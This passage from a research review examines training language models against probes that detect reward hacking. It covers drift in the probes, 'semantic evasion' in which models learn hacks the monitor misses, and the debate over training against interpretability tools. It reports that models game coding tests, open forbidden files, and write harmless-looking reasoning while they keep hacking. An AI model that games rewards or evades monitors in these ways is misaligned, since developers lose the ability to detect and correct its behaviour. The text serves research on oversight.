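A better match between probe and hack is the most likely explanation. The shortcut direction separates hacks from other rollouts with an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.84 for the deception probe. Whether the probe's data comes from the training environment apparently matters less, because the shortcut sentences and the synthetic software tasks both came from elsewhere, though both describe cheating an evaluation. Wong and colleagues tested the match most directly with their in-domain probe, but they used a different problem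 set from their main deception runs, which complicates the comparison. Wu and Tang built a deception direction and a shortcut direction by the same method, so comparing the two in training would have been a cleaner test, but they trained with only the shortcut direction.

The penalty rule also matters. In a controlled test with the same direction and the same models, the multiplicative rule lowered hacking by 59 to 75 points and the additive rule by 31 to 35. Nobody has compared token penalties with whole-response penalties while keeping the probe fixed. Whole-response penalties worked in *Steering RL Training* and on Countdown, so a token penalty isn't essential. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's difference-of-means run collapsed despite using a token penalty, so it isn't sufficient either.

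Regularisation is a third possible explanation for the success. These training runs include a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving its token probabilities away from the original model's. Its coefficient was 0.02 in Ustaomeroglu and Qu's runs and 0.001 in the LeetCode studies. The larger value didn't prevent hacking in the unguided runs, so it can't explain the success by itself, but it may have helped the probes. Nobody has varied it in an experiment with a probe penalty. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* shows that a different KL penalty, applied only to the model's predictions on the prompt and not to the response, can limit hacking without a probe. On three tasks it kept hacking below 3%, while standard training reached rates of up to 100%. That makes it a useful baseline for future probe experiments.

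The small number of seeds limits what we can conclude from the successes. Even if 63% of runs with a given probe ended in hacking, three runs would all stay clean 5% of the time. Ten runs would all stay clean equally often if the hacking rate were 26%. Chance still probably doesn't explain the main disagreement, since the in-domain probe also suppressed hacking in the ten-seed study. Training length is a more serious concern, because the direct loss penalties failed only after 300 steps. Countdown training lasted about 150 updates and Wu and Tang's runs lasted 200 steps, so hacking might have returned in either with longer training.

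The tasks also differ greatly in how much reward a model can earn without hacking. The Countdown models could earn nearly the full reward honestly, while Qwen3-4B began with a solve rate of 20% on LeetCode. The LeetCode experiments with easier problems and capped numbers of correct rollouts show that the amount of reward available without hacking matters.

Another difference is that the prompts for GPT-OSS-20B and Countdown forbid the hack, while the LeetCode prompt doesn't mention it. A model that has just read a rule may represent breaking it more distinctly, which would make the hack easier for the probe to detect. Adding the same prohibition to the LeetCode prompt and training with a probe penalty would test this, but none of these studies did so.

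The table below brings the experiments together. Hacking rates refer to responses unless the entry mentions runs.

| Study | Model and task | Probe data | Use of the score | Seeds and length | Hacking without and with the probe | Task performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Steering RL Training* | Qwen3-4B, LeetCode | Hacks of the same kind | Fixed penalty per response | 3 seeds, 200 steps | 79% → 0% | Better than with an LLM judge |
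| Wong and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, LeetCode | General deception | Fixed penalty per response | 10 seeds, 400 steps | All runs → most runs | Slightly below the untrained model |
| Wong and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, easier LeetCode set | Hacks from three earlier runs | Fixed penalty per response | 10 seeds, 400 steps | Suppressed on old and new seeds | – |
| Wong and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, medical chat | Prompted sycophancy | Screening, low threshold, easier questions | 10 seeds, 400 steps | Down 22.4 points | Down 1.2 points |
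| Wong and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, biographies | Labelled inventions | Screening, low threshold, easier prompts | 10 seeds, 200 steps | Down 9 points | Correctness unchanged at 0.11 |
| Wu and Tang | Phi-4-mini, LeetCode | Sentences about gaming a metric | Multiplicative penalty | 200 steps | 99.9% → 24.9% | 1.2% → 12.0% solved |
| Wu and Tang | Llama-3.2-3B, LeetCode | Same | Same | 200 steps | 78.9% → 15.1% | 1.9% → 5.1% solved |
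| Wu and Tang | Qwen3-4B, LeetCode | Same | Same | 200 steps | 79.0% → 18.1% | 11.5% → 20.1% solved |
| Wu and Tang | Qwen3-8B, LeetCode | Same | Same | 200 steps | 75.2% → 16.0% | 14.0% → 24.5% solved |
| Ustaomeroglu and Qu | GPT-OSS-20B, coding with three exploits | Synthetic texts showing the exploits | Token penalty, with RET or a linear probe | 3 seeds, 720 steps | Common → near zero | Above unguided training |
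| Ustaomeroglu and Qu | Same | Same | Token penalty, with difference of means | Stopped at step 90 | – | Reward collapsed to zero |
| Fel and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B, Countdown | File requests, or synthetic software tasks | Penalty or bonus relative to the group | 3 seeds, about 150 updates | 100% → near zero | 0% → 96–98% solved honestly |

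## Does a probe still work after the model is trained on its verdicts?

If a probe flags fewer and fewer rollouts during a run, the model may have stopped hacking, or the probe may have stopped detecting hacks. In the experiments so far, researchers could tell these apart because they knew the loophole and could count hacks without the probe. A developer who relies on the probe can't do this. Even if hacking really has stopped, training may have made the probe worse at detecting hacks, so that it would miss the next one.

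A probe's score for a hack can fall because the model writes its hacks differently, or because the changed weights produce different hidden states for the same text. Researchers can separate these causes by running saved text through saved copies of the model.

### Rescoring and replay

A researcher rescores a response from late in training by running it through the original model and applying the probe to the hidden states. Neither the weights nor the probe has changed, so the score depends only on the text. If late hacks score low on the original model, training has shifted the model towards hacks that the probe would have misjudged from the start. Wong and colleagues call this semantic evasion. The researcher then scores the same response using the trained model. Representation drift is the trained model's score minus the original model's score. A negative value means training has lowered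 the score of unchanged text.

Let s₀ be the score with the original model's hidden states and sₜ the score with the trained model's. For early hacks x₀ and late hacks xₜ, the change in the average score splits into two parts:

sₜ(xₜ) − s₀(x₀) = [s₀(xₜ) − s₀(x₀)] + [sₜ(xₜ) − s₀(xₜ)]

The first bracket is the effect of the new wording and the second is the drift. Suppose early hacks had an average probe score of 0.80 and late hacks average 0.30 in the trained model. If the late hacks average 0.60 when scored from the original model's hidden states, the wording accounts for 0.20 of the fall and drift for 0.30.

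In replay, the researcher feeds hacks labelled before the run to later checkpoints. The text stays the same, so any loss of recall comes from changes in the hidden states. Recall can be much more sensitive than the average score. In the run described earlier where false alarms alone caused drift, recall on known hacks nearly halved, although the average drift was only about −0.2.

Measuring drift requires the original weights but no labels. The weights are easy to keep when training changes only a small adapter, as in Wong and colleagues' runs, because removing the adapter restores the original model. Measuring semantic evasion requires labelled late hacks and, for comparison, the probe's recall on early ones. The comparison is needed because the deception probe missed about half of all hacks before training, so many hacks would get a low score even if the model learned to hack without changing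 its style.

The word "evasion" doesn't imply that the model is trying to hide anything. Fel and colleagues use "circumvention" to avoid attributing intentions to the training algorithm.

### Semantic evasion came first

Wong and colleagues tracked semantic evasion and representation drift during the LeetCode runs in which the deception probe's flags reduced the reward. In all of these runs, the models first learnt to hack through semantic evasion, and representation drift came only after hacking had become the dominant behaviour. Both were present by the end of training, so anyone who examined only the final model might have blamed drift for the hacking. Correcting the probe for drift throughout the run would not have stopped these hacks from spreading, because the probe misjudged them at the start.

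The way GRPO calculates advantages may explain the delay. Suppose all 16 rollouts in a group are successful hacks and the probe flags eight of them. With a penalty of 3.0, the flagged hacks get a reward of 0.5 and the others get 3.5, which gives advantages of −1 and +1. The rewards differ only because of the probe's verdict, so the whole update favours hacks with low probe scores. Earlier in the run, much of the training signal comes from differences between correct and incorrect code.

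The amount of drift varied widely between set-ups:

| Runs with a probe penalty | Average drift | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Deception probe | −0.24 | −0.37 to −0.12 |
| In-domain probe, new seeds | −0.32 | −0.36 to −0.27 |
| In-domain probe, the seeds it was built from | 0.0 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| Runs that collapsed into useless answers | −0.62 | −0.80 to −0.45 |

Judged by the model's responses, the in-domain probe suppressed hacking on both old and new seeds, but drift on the new seeds was at least as large as under the deception probe. Wong and colleagues conclude that a probe must match a run's representations very closely to avoid drift. Three old seeds are thin evidence for this, since a seed mainly changes the order of the problems and nobody has tested why the order should matter so much. The result is also hard to use, because a developer would have to let each run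 end in hacking before repeating it with a probe.

In the collapsed runs, a low probe score can be misleading. The function from an earlier example that returns its input unchanged scored 0.03. Its drift was −0.65, so the original model's hidden states would have given it 0.68. The line that prints "Hello, world!" scored 0.14 and would originally have scored 0.84. These answers escaped most of the penalty because the hidden states had changed. By contrast, a response that turned into random words had zero drift.

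Wong and colleagues also checked whether the drift spread through the model. They had trained probes on five layers with the same data but penalised only the score from layer 22. Scores drifted strongly at layer 22 and somewhat at layer 18, barely changed at layer 9, and rose slightly at layers 27 and 35. In one run the team plotted in detail, the score near the top of the model rose before any hacking appeared, then fell back as drift began at layer 22. Probes whose scores are not used in the reward could therefore give a useful second reading for little extra work.

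Screening caused no drift, although some screened runs still ended in hacking through semantic evasion. Unlike a penalty, screening doesn't push the model away from high-scoring text. Among the other set-ups, those with larger penalties relative to the rest of the reward tended to drift more, but the correlation was only −0.24, so relative penalty size accounts for about 6% of the variation in drift.

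### Changing the response or changing its score

A penalty can lower the average probe score without reducing hacking. Fel and colleagues show why by splitting the gradient of the penalty into two terms. In simplified form, let π(y) be the probability that the model writes response y, and s(y) the probe's score for it. The average score is

S = Σ π(y) × s(y)

Both factors depend on the model's weights, so the product rule gives

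∇S = Σ s(y) × ∇π(y) + Σ π(y) × ∇s(y)

The term with ∇π(y) changes which responses the model samples. The term with ∇s(y) changes the score of a fixed response.

Suppose a model writes a hack with probability 0.4 and an honest solution with probability 0.6, and the probe scores them 0.9 and 0.1. The average score is 0.42. Training can lower the average to 0.18 either by reducing the probability of the hack to 0.1 or by reducing the hack's score to 0.3. In the second case, the model still hacks as often as before.

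An ordinary reward penalty uses only the ∇π term, because the algorithm treats a finished response's score as a fixed number. The direct loss penalty of Ustaomeroglu and Qu leaves the advantages unchanged and adds only the ∇s term, so it can make hacks rarer only indirectly, through the effect of the changed hidden states on later text. This may be why hacking eventually returned in most of those runs.

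The probe's score s(y) for a given text can change during training even if the update leaves out the ∇s term. The same weights determine both what the model writes and its hidden states, so an update that favours low-scoring text can also lower the score of text that hasn't changed. Only a probe on a frozen copy of the model prevents this entirely. Even then, when Fel and colleagues used such a probe to train models against harmful answers for much longer than usual, the models drifted into moralising passages or repeated refusals, which scored low for harmfulness but were of little use.

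The two terms had very different effects on the probe in the Countdown experiment, where the hack was opening a forbidden file. Every ten updates, Fel and colleagues ran held-out rollouts from the original model through the trained one and applied the original probe. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the probe's accuracy on the two classes, so guessing gives 0.5. Balanced accuracy started at 0.98. When gradients flowed through the score, it fell to 0.57 by update 150, even though hacking had nearly stopped. The other versions of the penalty left it at 0.87 to 0.90.

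A further test isolated the ∇s term. Fel and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and a Llama 3 model against harmful answers, using scores from a frozen copy, and then added a penalty whose gradients passed through a probe on the model being trained. With the penalty, the original probe's AUC was 0.67 on Mistral, 0.15 lower than without it, and 0.74 on Llama, 0.10 lower. Each result comes from a single seed, but both models changed in the direction the equation predicts.

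### Known hacks that no longer raise an alarm

After training GPT-OSS-20B for 720 steps, Ustaomeroglu and Qu replayed the 553 labelled responses from their original detection test, 278 of them hacks, with each monitor and its thresholds unchanged. Each of the four monitors had served as a direct loss penalty in three training runs. Across those 12 runs, they presented a known hack 3,336 times and no alarm fired, even in the two runs where hacking had stayed near zero.

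RET, the monitor that summarises all the hidden states up to each token, could still distinguish hacking tokens from others. Its token AUC was 0.992 to 0.993, almost the same as the 0.995 in the original test. Hacking tokens now scored below the cut-off but still higher than ordinary tokens.

The form of the penalty may explain this. For RET, the penalty applied only to tokens that scored above 0.5, so it pushed hacking tokens below 0.5 but not all the way down to the level of ordinary tokens. The alarm did not go off because it requires 20 tokens above 0.7.

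An invented example with six responses shows the difference between a misplaced threshold and a probe that can no longer separate the classes:

| | Scores of hacks | Scores of other responses | Hacks flagged at 0.5 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 | 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |
| Misplaced threshold | 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 | 0.10, 0.05, 0.02 | 0 of 3 | 1.00 |
| Lost separation | 0.40, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.35, 0.20, 0.02 | 0 of 3 | 0.56 |

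Recall at the old threshold is zero whether the threshold is misplaced or the probe has lost separation. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 restores a perfect monitor in the first case, but no threshold works well in the second. A replay test should therefore report the AUC as well as recall to distinguish the two cases.

A misplaced threshold seems to explain Ustaomeroglu and Qu's result, at least for RET. They did not test whether a new threshold would restore the alarm on whole responses, or whether it would keep working if the penalty continued.

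Reward penalties degraded the monitors far less. After 720 steps of token penalties, RET and the linear probe still flagged nearly all the known hacks at their old thresholds and raised few false alarms. RET detected the hacks somewhat better than the linear probe, although the two had suppressed hacking equally well. These results are all for supplied text. The trained models hardly ever hacked, so there were few new hacks on which to test the monitors.

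### Five levels of monitoring

A low AUC shows that the old probe no longer works, but the model's hidden states may still distinguish hacks from honest work. Fel and colleagues define five levels of monitoring, each of which changes more of the original set-up:

| Level | What reads the concept | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original probe | Everything |
| 2 | A new linear probe | Type of probe, layer and model |
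| 3 | A new nonlinear probe | Layer and model |
| 4 | A probe on a different layer | Model |
| 5 | A different model that reads the input or output | Nothing |

Success at level 5 shows that the behaviour can be detected from the text, but it isn't evidence about the trained model's hidden states. At level 2, success means that the concept is still linearly readable, but a developer who had kept using the old probe would have been relying on a monitor that no longer worked in the meantime.

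In most of the settings Fel and colleagues tested, a new linear probe was enough to detect the concept after training. On Countdown, it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.97 to 0.98 at every checkpoint, including those where the original probe was near chance. On harmful answers, 400 updates with gradients passed through the probe's score reduced the original probe's AUC on Mistral to 0.30, so it usually scored safe answers as more harmful than harmful ones. New linear probes reached an AUC of 0.83 to 0.87 on that model, and nonlinear probes added only 0.02 to 0.04.

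Moving the probe to a different layer is a less reliable fix when training sends gradients through the probe's score, because those gradients can change any earlier layer. In the Mistral and Llama runs, the penalty used activations from layer 19, but the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards. Wong and colleagues' reward penalties, by contrast, left most other layers usable.

Sometimes even a new linear probe fails although the information remains. Fel and colleagues found this in an image model trained to recognise birds, after applying a method that removes the linear trace of the background. At the treated layer, the original linear probe had an AUC of 0.44 and a new one 0.59, while nonlinear probes stayed above 0.98. The average hidden states for the two backgrounds had become equal, but the variation around those averages still differed. Two layers later, linear probes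 worked again. A linear probe that performs at chance is therefore weak evidence that a model no longer represents a concept.

The angle between the old and new concept directions is a poor substitute for these tests. When Fel and colleagues trained Mistral with scores from a frozen copy, the harmfulness direction turned by about 50 degrees (a cosine similarity of 0.64), but the original probe still had an AUC of 0.84. Training through the probe turned the direction only slightly further, by up to 62 degrees, and ruined the probe. A direction that has barely moved, as in Wu and Tang's unpenalised runs, is reassuring, but a large angle is weak evidence of how well the old probe still works.

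### Do reward penalties alone cause drift?

The studies disagree about this. Wong and colleagues state that ordinary reward penalties are sufficient, contrary to the earlier work by Taufeeque and colleagues from which they took their measure of drift. The other two studies found mostly intact probes after reward penalties:

| Study and test | Before training | After reward penalties | After gradients through the score |
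|---|---|---|---|
| Fel and colleagues, Countdown, balanced accuracy | 0.98 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.57 |
| Fel and colleagues, harmful answers, AUC | 0.87 | 0.84–0.86 | 0.58–0.64 |
| Ustaomeroglu and Qu, RET, known hacks flagged | 278 of 278 | Nearly all | None |
| Wong and colleagues, one run at the loosest threshold, recall | 89% | 48% | Not tested |

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a working probe. A probe whose balanced accuracy falls from 0.98 to about 0.88 is still a useful monitor, but its average error rate has risen from 2% to about 12%, and the result would sound much worse if it were described as drift.

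Training can degrade a probe even when the reward doesn't depend on it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) follows a probe for information stated in the prompt while a model trains with GRPO on a coding reward. The frozen probe's performance fell steadily from 0.864 to 0.714, and refitting it at each checkpoint recovered only about half of the loss. Duan likewise found that frozen probes deteriorated after ordinary fine-tuning, to very different degrees. In *Honesty Is a Race*, however, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) rewarded a three-billion-parameter model for claims that a checker could not verify. The model learnt to bluff on logic problems, but a linear probe fitted before training could still read the true answer.

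To show that a penalty causes drift, an experiment therefore has to compare it with similar training that doesn't penalise the score. On Countdown, one version of the penalty used scores from a separate frozen model, so it could not have rewarded changes in the trained model's hidden states. The original probe's accuracy still ended in the same range of 0.87 to 0.90, which suggests that general training caused much of the decline. On harmful answers, the AUC was 0.87 without a harm penalty and 0.84 to 0.86 when the same probe was used as a reward.

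Wong and colleagues' claim that a reward penalty can cause drift is well supported for this model and task. General training is a poor explanation, because their screened runs trained on the same problems for the same number of steps and showed no drift. The drift was also concentrated near the penalised layer, layer 22, and general training would not be expected to affect that layer in particular.

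The results might differ because some probes were under more continuing training pressure than others. Hacking on Countdown nearly stopped within ten updates, and the penalty there shrinks when all rollouts in a group earn similar rewards, so there was soon little left to penalise. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's monitors raised few false alarms on a model that rarely hacked, and a stronger KL penalty kept the model closer to its original behaviour. The deception probe, by contrast, kept penalising either hacks or honest code for hundreds of steps. But this doesn't easily explain why the in-domain probe, which was accurate and suppressed hacking, still drifted by −0.32 on new seeds. Running one probe on one task with several strengths of KL penalty would help test the explanation.

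### Recalibrating and refitting

If the probe's AUC on replayed text is still high, it may only need a new threshold, which a researcher can choose using a labelled replay set. Early in a run, when hacks are rare, the researcher can instead set the threshold on current rollouts by counting every flag as a false alarm. This is unsafe later. If half of the rollouts are hacks, a threshold that flags 5% of all rollouts will miss at least 90% of the hacks.

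If the AUC has fallen, the probe needs new weights, but refitting for representation drift doesn't require new examples. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues (2026) refitted their harmfulness probes after every model update with the same 750 harmful and 750 harmless completions. Running the old text through the current model produces up-to-date hidden states, and the old labels still apply. Duan's repair, which maps the new hidden states back onto the old ones, doesn't need labels, but Duan did not test it on models trained against a probe.

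Refitting for semantic evasion requires fresh labelled hacks. Rerunning the current model on the old examples doesn't help, because they don't contain the new style. The probe can't supply the missing examples either, because it fails to flag them. If 1% of rollouts are hacks of a new kind, a researcher would have to check about 5,000 randomly chosen rollouts to find 50. A second monitor could narrow the search, but it may miss the same hacks. In Wong and colleagues' runs against the Qwen3 235B judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. A developer with a cheap and reliable way to label hacks would have less need for the probe because, as Ustaomeroglu and Qu note, such a detector could itself serve as the monitor.

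Libon and colleagues trained models using gradients passed through a probe's score, and the outcome depended on whether they refit the probe during training. When they kept the probe frozen, the model's hidden states moved to the "harmless" side of the boundary while its answers stayed harmful. Harmful answers became much rarer when they updated the probe continuously, and general ability held up. Training against deception probes also made Qwen3-14B more honest. In both cases, a new probe trained on the final model performed about as well as one trained on the original model.

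Fel and colleagues repeated the harmfulness experiment and found that the original probe failed whether or not the training probe was refitted. The two papers agree on these facts. The "monitorability" in Libon and colleagues' title exists at level 2, where a developer has labels and fits a new probe, but not at level 1.

Frequent refitting might push a feature into a form that linear probes can't read. In a toy network, Fel and colleagues repeatedly located an unwanted feature with a linear method and deleted it. When they did this at least every ten steps, linear probes found almost nothing, but the network kept using the feature in a nonlinear form that a small neural network could read almost perfectly. With 20 or more steps between deletions, the feature came back in a form that linear probes could read. Deletion is harsher than a penalty, and the language models showed little sign of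 the same effect, since nonlinear probes barely outperformed linear ones. Still, occasionally fitting a nonlinear probe would be a useful check when a linear probe is refitted often.

The replay set has to be large enough to show a decline in the probe's recall before it becomes serious. If a probe's true recall is 90%, a test on 50 known hacks has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so a drop of 5 points could easily be chance. With 278 hacks, as in Ustaomeroglu and Qu's set, the standard error is 1.8 points. The replay set should be left out of every refit, because a probe fitted to it would pass the test even if it had become worse at recognising other hacks.

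## Should a probe's verdict enter the reward at all?

Some AI safety researchers object to putting a probe's verdict in the reward even when the penalty stops the hacking. They fear that training will make the probe unreliable, leaving developers unable to see what the model does next. Others accept the danger but want experiments to measure it.

### The case against

In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) argues that developers should train a model only on its final output, never on the process behind it or on the verdict of an interpretability tool, which reads that process. Developers need such tools to detect misbehaviour, and a model rewarded for satisfying them can learn to do so while still misbehaving. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes a similar argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky made in 2022. He wrote that training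 against a detector of bad thoughts favours better thoughts, but also bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

Mowshowitz's main evidence comes from written reasoning, not from probes. He was responding to *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, an OpenAI study by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025). In the study, a separate language model monitored a coding model's reasoning and flagged plans to hack. When the flags lowered the reward, the coding model at first became more capable without hacking more. With further training, it kept hacking but wrote harmless-looking reasoning. Mowshowitz extends the warning to interpretability tools in general and expects the same result even if developers keep updating the monitor.

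He also warns about indirect pressure, because any decision that uses the tool's findings and affects a model selects, to some degree, for models that look good to the tool. The force of the objection therefore depends partly on how many verdicts are used. A 400-step LeetCode run with a penalty uses 102,400 probe verdicts, one for each rollout, while a researcher deciding whether to keep the finished model might use only one.

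The later probe experiments only partly support the warning. After direct loss penalties, none of the 3,336 replays of known hacks raised an alarm, but several probes still worked after ordinary reward penalties.

### The case for studying it

*It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training* (Neel Nanda, 2026) defends research into this practice but does not recommend that developers adopt it. Nanda, who co-authored the LeetCode experiments with Wong, points out that all training rewards some proxy for what developers want. By convention, developers may train on behaviour but should not train on written reasoning or hidden states. He sees no principle behind this convention, only empirical questions that were still unanswered. Hidden states might also let developers specify things that are hard to judge from an output, such as whether a model behaved well only because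 it noticed a test.

Nanda adds that evading a probe only has to be harder than doing the task honestly, not impossible, because training usually takes the easiest route to a higher reward. The results described earlier fit this idea. On the Countdown puzzles, where honest work could earn almost the full reward, hacking stopped and the probe remained usable. Most models trained against the deception probe on hard LeetCode problems, where honest reward was scarce, learnt to hack.

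A commenter on Nanda's post replied that developers need a detector they have not trained against. Developers who train on behaviour can still check the written reasoning and then the hidden states, but if they train on the hidden states and the alarms stop, they have nothing deeper to check. The commenter also feared that companies would assume a useful method was safe until somebody proved otherwise. Nanda answered that developers can examine hidden states with many tools, so if a linear probe fails, a nonlinear probe or a probe for another concept may still work. He also doubts that interpretability is reliable enough yet to serve as the final check his critics want to protect.

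Nanda had expected engineering difficulties to keep the practice out of the largest training runs for now. Another commenter estimated that adding a probe's score to the reward would take a few days at most. Nanda conceded that this version would be easier than he had suggested, but still expected companies to need a significant benefit before accepting the added complexity.

Two of Nanda's open questions now have partial answers. In February 2026, he didn't know whether a new probe would work on a model trained against a frozen one, or how much it would help to keep gradients from passing through the probe. By November, Fel and colleagues had found that new linear probes usually worked, and that the original probe kept working much better when gradients didn't pass through it. Nanda also suspected that regularly refitting the probe during training would do more lasting damage than keeping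 it frozen. The evidence is mixed. Libon and colleagues refitted constantly without such damage, but frequent deletion in a toy network did hide a feature from linear probes.

Fel and colleagues, who work at the interpretability company Goodfire, are more favourable than Nanda to including a probe's verdict in the reward. They argue that many different models can earn the same reward, so the reward alone can't select the one that earns it in the intended way, and that a probe can add this missing requirement. They distinguish between what a model expresses and what it relies on. For example, a reader can see that a résumé mentions the applicant's gender, but only the internals of the model screening it can show whether the model's score depends on gender.

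This is a good argument for shaping what a model relies on, but most of the reward hacks in these studies are expressed in the model's output. A replacement test function, for example, is readable in the response. Fel and colleagues themselves note that a model that observes the output can usually measure what the output expresses. For the LeetCode hack, a probe's advantages over a judge are therefore that it uses less compute and gives finer scores, and neither requires putting the verdict in the reward.

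### How strongly should the score count?

Wong and colleagues rank three ways of acting on a probe's score by how much signal each gives the model about the monitor. A progressive penalty, proportional to the score, gives the most signal, a fixed, thresholded penalty gives less, and screening gives the least.

A small example shows the difference. Suppose four rollouts all fail honestly and earn 0.5 each. The full penalty is 3.0 and the threshold is 0.48. The advantages are then:

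| Probe score | Progressive penalty | Thresholded penalty | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | +1.07 | +0.58 | 0 |
| 0.20 | +0.53 | +0.58 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0 | +0.58 | 0 |
| 0.60 | −1.60 | −1.73 | no effect |

The progressive penalty favours the lowest score, even among the three rollouts below the 0.48 threshold. With the thresholded penalty, the model learns only to stay below that threshold, and with screening it learns nothing from this group.

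Doubling the penalty would leave every number in the table unchanged, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. The penalty's size matters only where it competes with a difference in task reward, which may be one reason that size predicts drift so poorly.

Across Wong and colleagues' set-ups, giving the monitor a larger share of the reward was correlated with fewer hacking runs (r = −0.65) and slightly more drift (r = −0.24, negative because drift lowers the probe's scores). The hacking correlation counts collapsed runs, in which the model gave up on coding, as failures, so those runs don't explain it. Within the range tested, a heavier penalty therefore reduced hacking more predictably than it damaged the probe.

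Half-weight penalties were too weak to remove the incentive to hack, while the double-weight progressive penalty made many runs collapse. No intervention in the study fully stopped hacking without some loss of performance.

Screening caused no drift, but hacks the probe misses stay in the batch and keep their full reward. Even with perfect labels, screening failed in some runs because the model learned to overwrite the tests from correct solutions, and on Countdown screening did worse than every probe penalty.

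Screening therefore protects the probe more reliably than it stops hacking. It suits a developer who wants to keep using the same probe after training. It brought no benefit for LLM judges in the coding experiments, perhaps because a judge doesn't rely on the trained model's hidden states and so isn't affected when they drift.

### Sending hacks into parameters that can be deleted

A flag can also determine which parts of a model learn from a rollout. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, call their version of this idea GRAFT. It works as follows:

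1. The researchers freeze the original model and add two sets of new neurons to every layer. The "retain" set is for wanted behaviour and the "forget" set is for hacking.
2. The model generates rollouts with both sets switched on. The monitor flags some of them but never changes their reward.
3. To get each advantage, the algorithm subtracts the average reward of the group's unflagged rollouts and divides by the standard deviation of the whole group.
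4. Unflagged rollouts update both sets. Flagged rollouts update only the forget set, at double strength.
5. Alongside this, the researchers switch the forget set off and train the retain set on a similar task without a loophole, which they call an anchor environment.
6. After training, they delete the forget set.

In the familiar group of 16, with a monitor that flags both hacks and nothing else, the updates are:

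| Rollouts | Advantage | Effect on the retain set | Effect on the forget set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct solutions | +1.98 | normal | normal |
| Two hacks | +1.98 | none | double |
| Twelve failures | −0.33 | normal | normal |

The hacks keep their high advantage, so the model can learn them. The doubling makes up for the parameters that flagged rollouts don't update. Without it, the model would learn flagged hacks more slowly than unflagged ones, which would indirectly reward it for avoiding the monitor. Ward and colleagues suggest that a model already earning reward through a detected hack gains less from discovering an undetected one.

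Ward and colleagues ran their main reinforcement learning experiment with Qwen3-8B on a programming version of Countdown. The model returns a solution and a test program, and earns the full reward if the solution passes that test. It can cheat by writing a test that always passes, removing the rule that each number appears once, or substituting an easier problem. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on examples, after which it hacked in 4.7% of its responses. The monitor detected every test that always passes and no other hack.

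With a reward penalty, the always-passing tests disappeared, but the model removed the number rule in about 26% of rollouts. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. A developer who saw only the monitor's flags would have thought the model was not hacking. Under GRAFT, the model wrote always-passing tests in up to 38% of rollouts while both sets were on. With the forget set deleted, it hacked in 1.6% of rollouts, counting every type of hack. It also solved more puzzles honestly than before training. The gain was about 16 points in the paper's text and 19 in one of its tables.

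Deleting half of the new neurons isn't enough by itself. When both sets learnt from every rollout and the researchers then deleted one, the model still hacked in about 22% of rollouts. A simpler method, inoculation prompting, did equally well in one variant, where only half of the prompts had the loophole. It asks for or permits the hack in the training prompts and removes that instruction afterwards.

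Ward and colleagues also trained a tiny model, SmolLM2-135M, in six toy environments. In one, the words "actually", "exactly", "quite" and "indeed" earned extra reward in answers about colours, and the monitor missed only "indeed". A penalty for flagged answers taught the model to use "indeed" constantly. GRAFT reduced hacking more than the other methods, but often made the model somewhat worse at the intended task. Without the anchor updates, performance on that task fell to near zero in two environments and below the original model's in another. In the main toy experiments, the anchor updates also included a penalty for flagged rollouts, so the monitor still had some influence on the reward.

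GRAFT depends on which hacks the monitor detects. When the researchers swapped the detectable and undetectable words in a toy addition task, the final model hacked about 60% of the time. The method also fails if the model hacks in every rollout, because the retain set then has no honest solutions to learn from.

In these reinforcement learning experiments, Ward and colleagues used simple rules with deliberate blind spots as monitors and tested no probes or LLM judges. A separate experiment with Qwen3-32B used labels from an LLM judge, but the model learnt from a fixed set of examples, so it could not discover ways around the monitor.

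A probe's false alarms could make GRAFT less effective. The main experiment used a rule designed not to raise any. If a probe wrongly flags 10% of correct solutions, whatever the model learns from them goes into the forget set, and the developer deletes it. Missed hacks may be less of a problem. In the toy environments, GRAFT led to less hacking than a penalty even when the monitor caught only a tenth of the detectable hacks, though those misses were random, unlike a real probe's. But GRAFT doesn't reward low probe scores, so it might cause as little drift as screening does.

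### A student project on correctness probes

Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) used one linear probe in several ways in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a student project for a Stanford reinforcement learning course. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on ordinary Countdown arithmetic, with an exact checker for the answers. The probe predicted whether an answer was correct, with an AUC of 0.98. Because correctness is desirable, training here rewards high probe scores instead of low ones.

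| Use of the probe | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Picking the best of 16 finished answers | +12.1 points |
| Multiplying the checker's reward by the probe's score | +2.8 points, not significant |
| Training on the four highest-scoring of every eight rollouts | +1.5 points, not significant |
| Replacing the checker's reward with the probe's score | −25 or −22 points, depending on the starting model |

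The gain in the first row is relative to a single answer from the same model and involves no training. The two small gains are relative to ordinary training with the checker. In the last row, the model learnt stylistic features that correlated with correct answers in the probe's training data.

Multiplying the probe's score by the checker's score is safer because the checker limits the probe's effect on the reward. The checker gives 1.0 for a correct answer and 0.1 for a readable but wrong one. If a wrong answer has a probe score of 0.95 and a correct one has 0.40, their rewards are 0.095 and 0.40, whereas the probe's score alone would give the wrong answer the higher reward.

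This protection doesn't carry over to reward hacking, where the checker itself is faulty. A LeetCode hack passes its own test and gets the full reward, so only the probe could reduce the product. The students also propose subtracting a probe-based prediction from the checker's reward, which would reduce noise without changing what the model is rewarded for. They support this with theory but no experimental comparison. The reward experiments used a very small model, so they are modest evidence that a probe becomes less safe as its influence on the reward grows.

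### Keeping a second probe out of training

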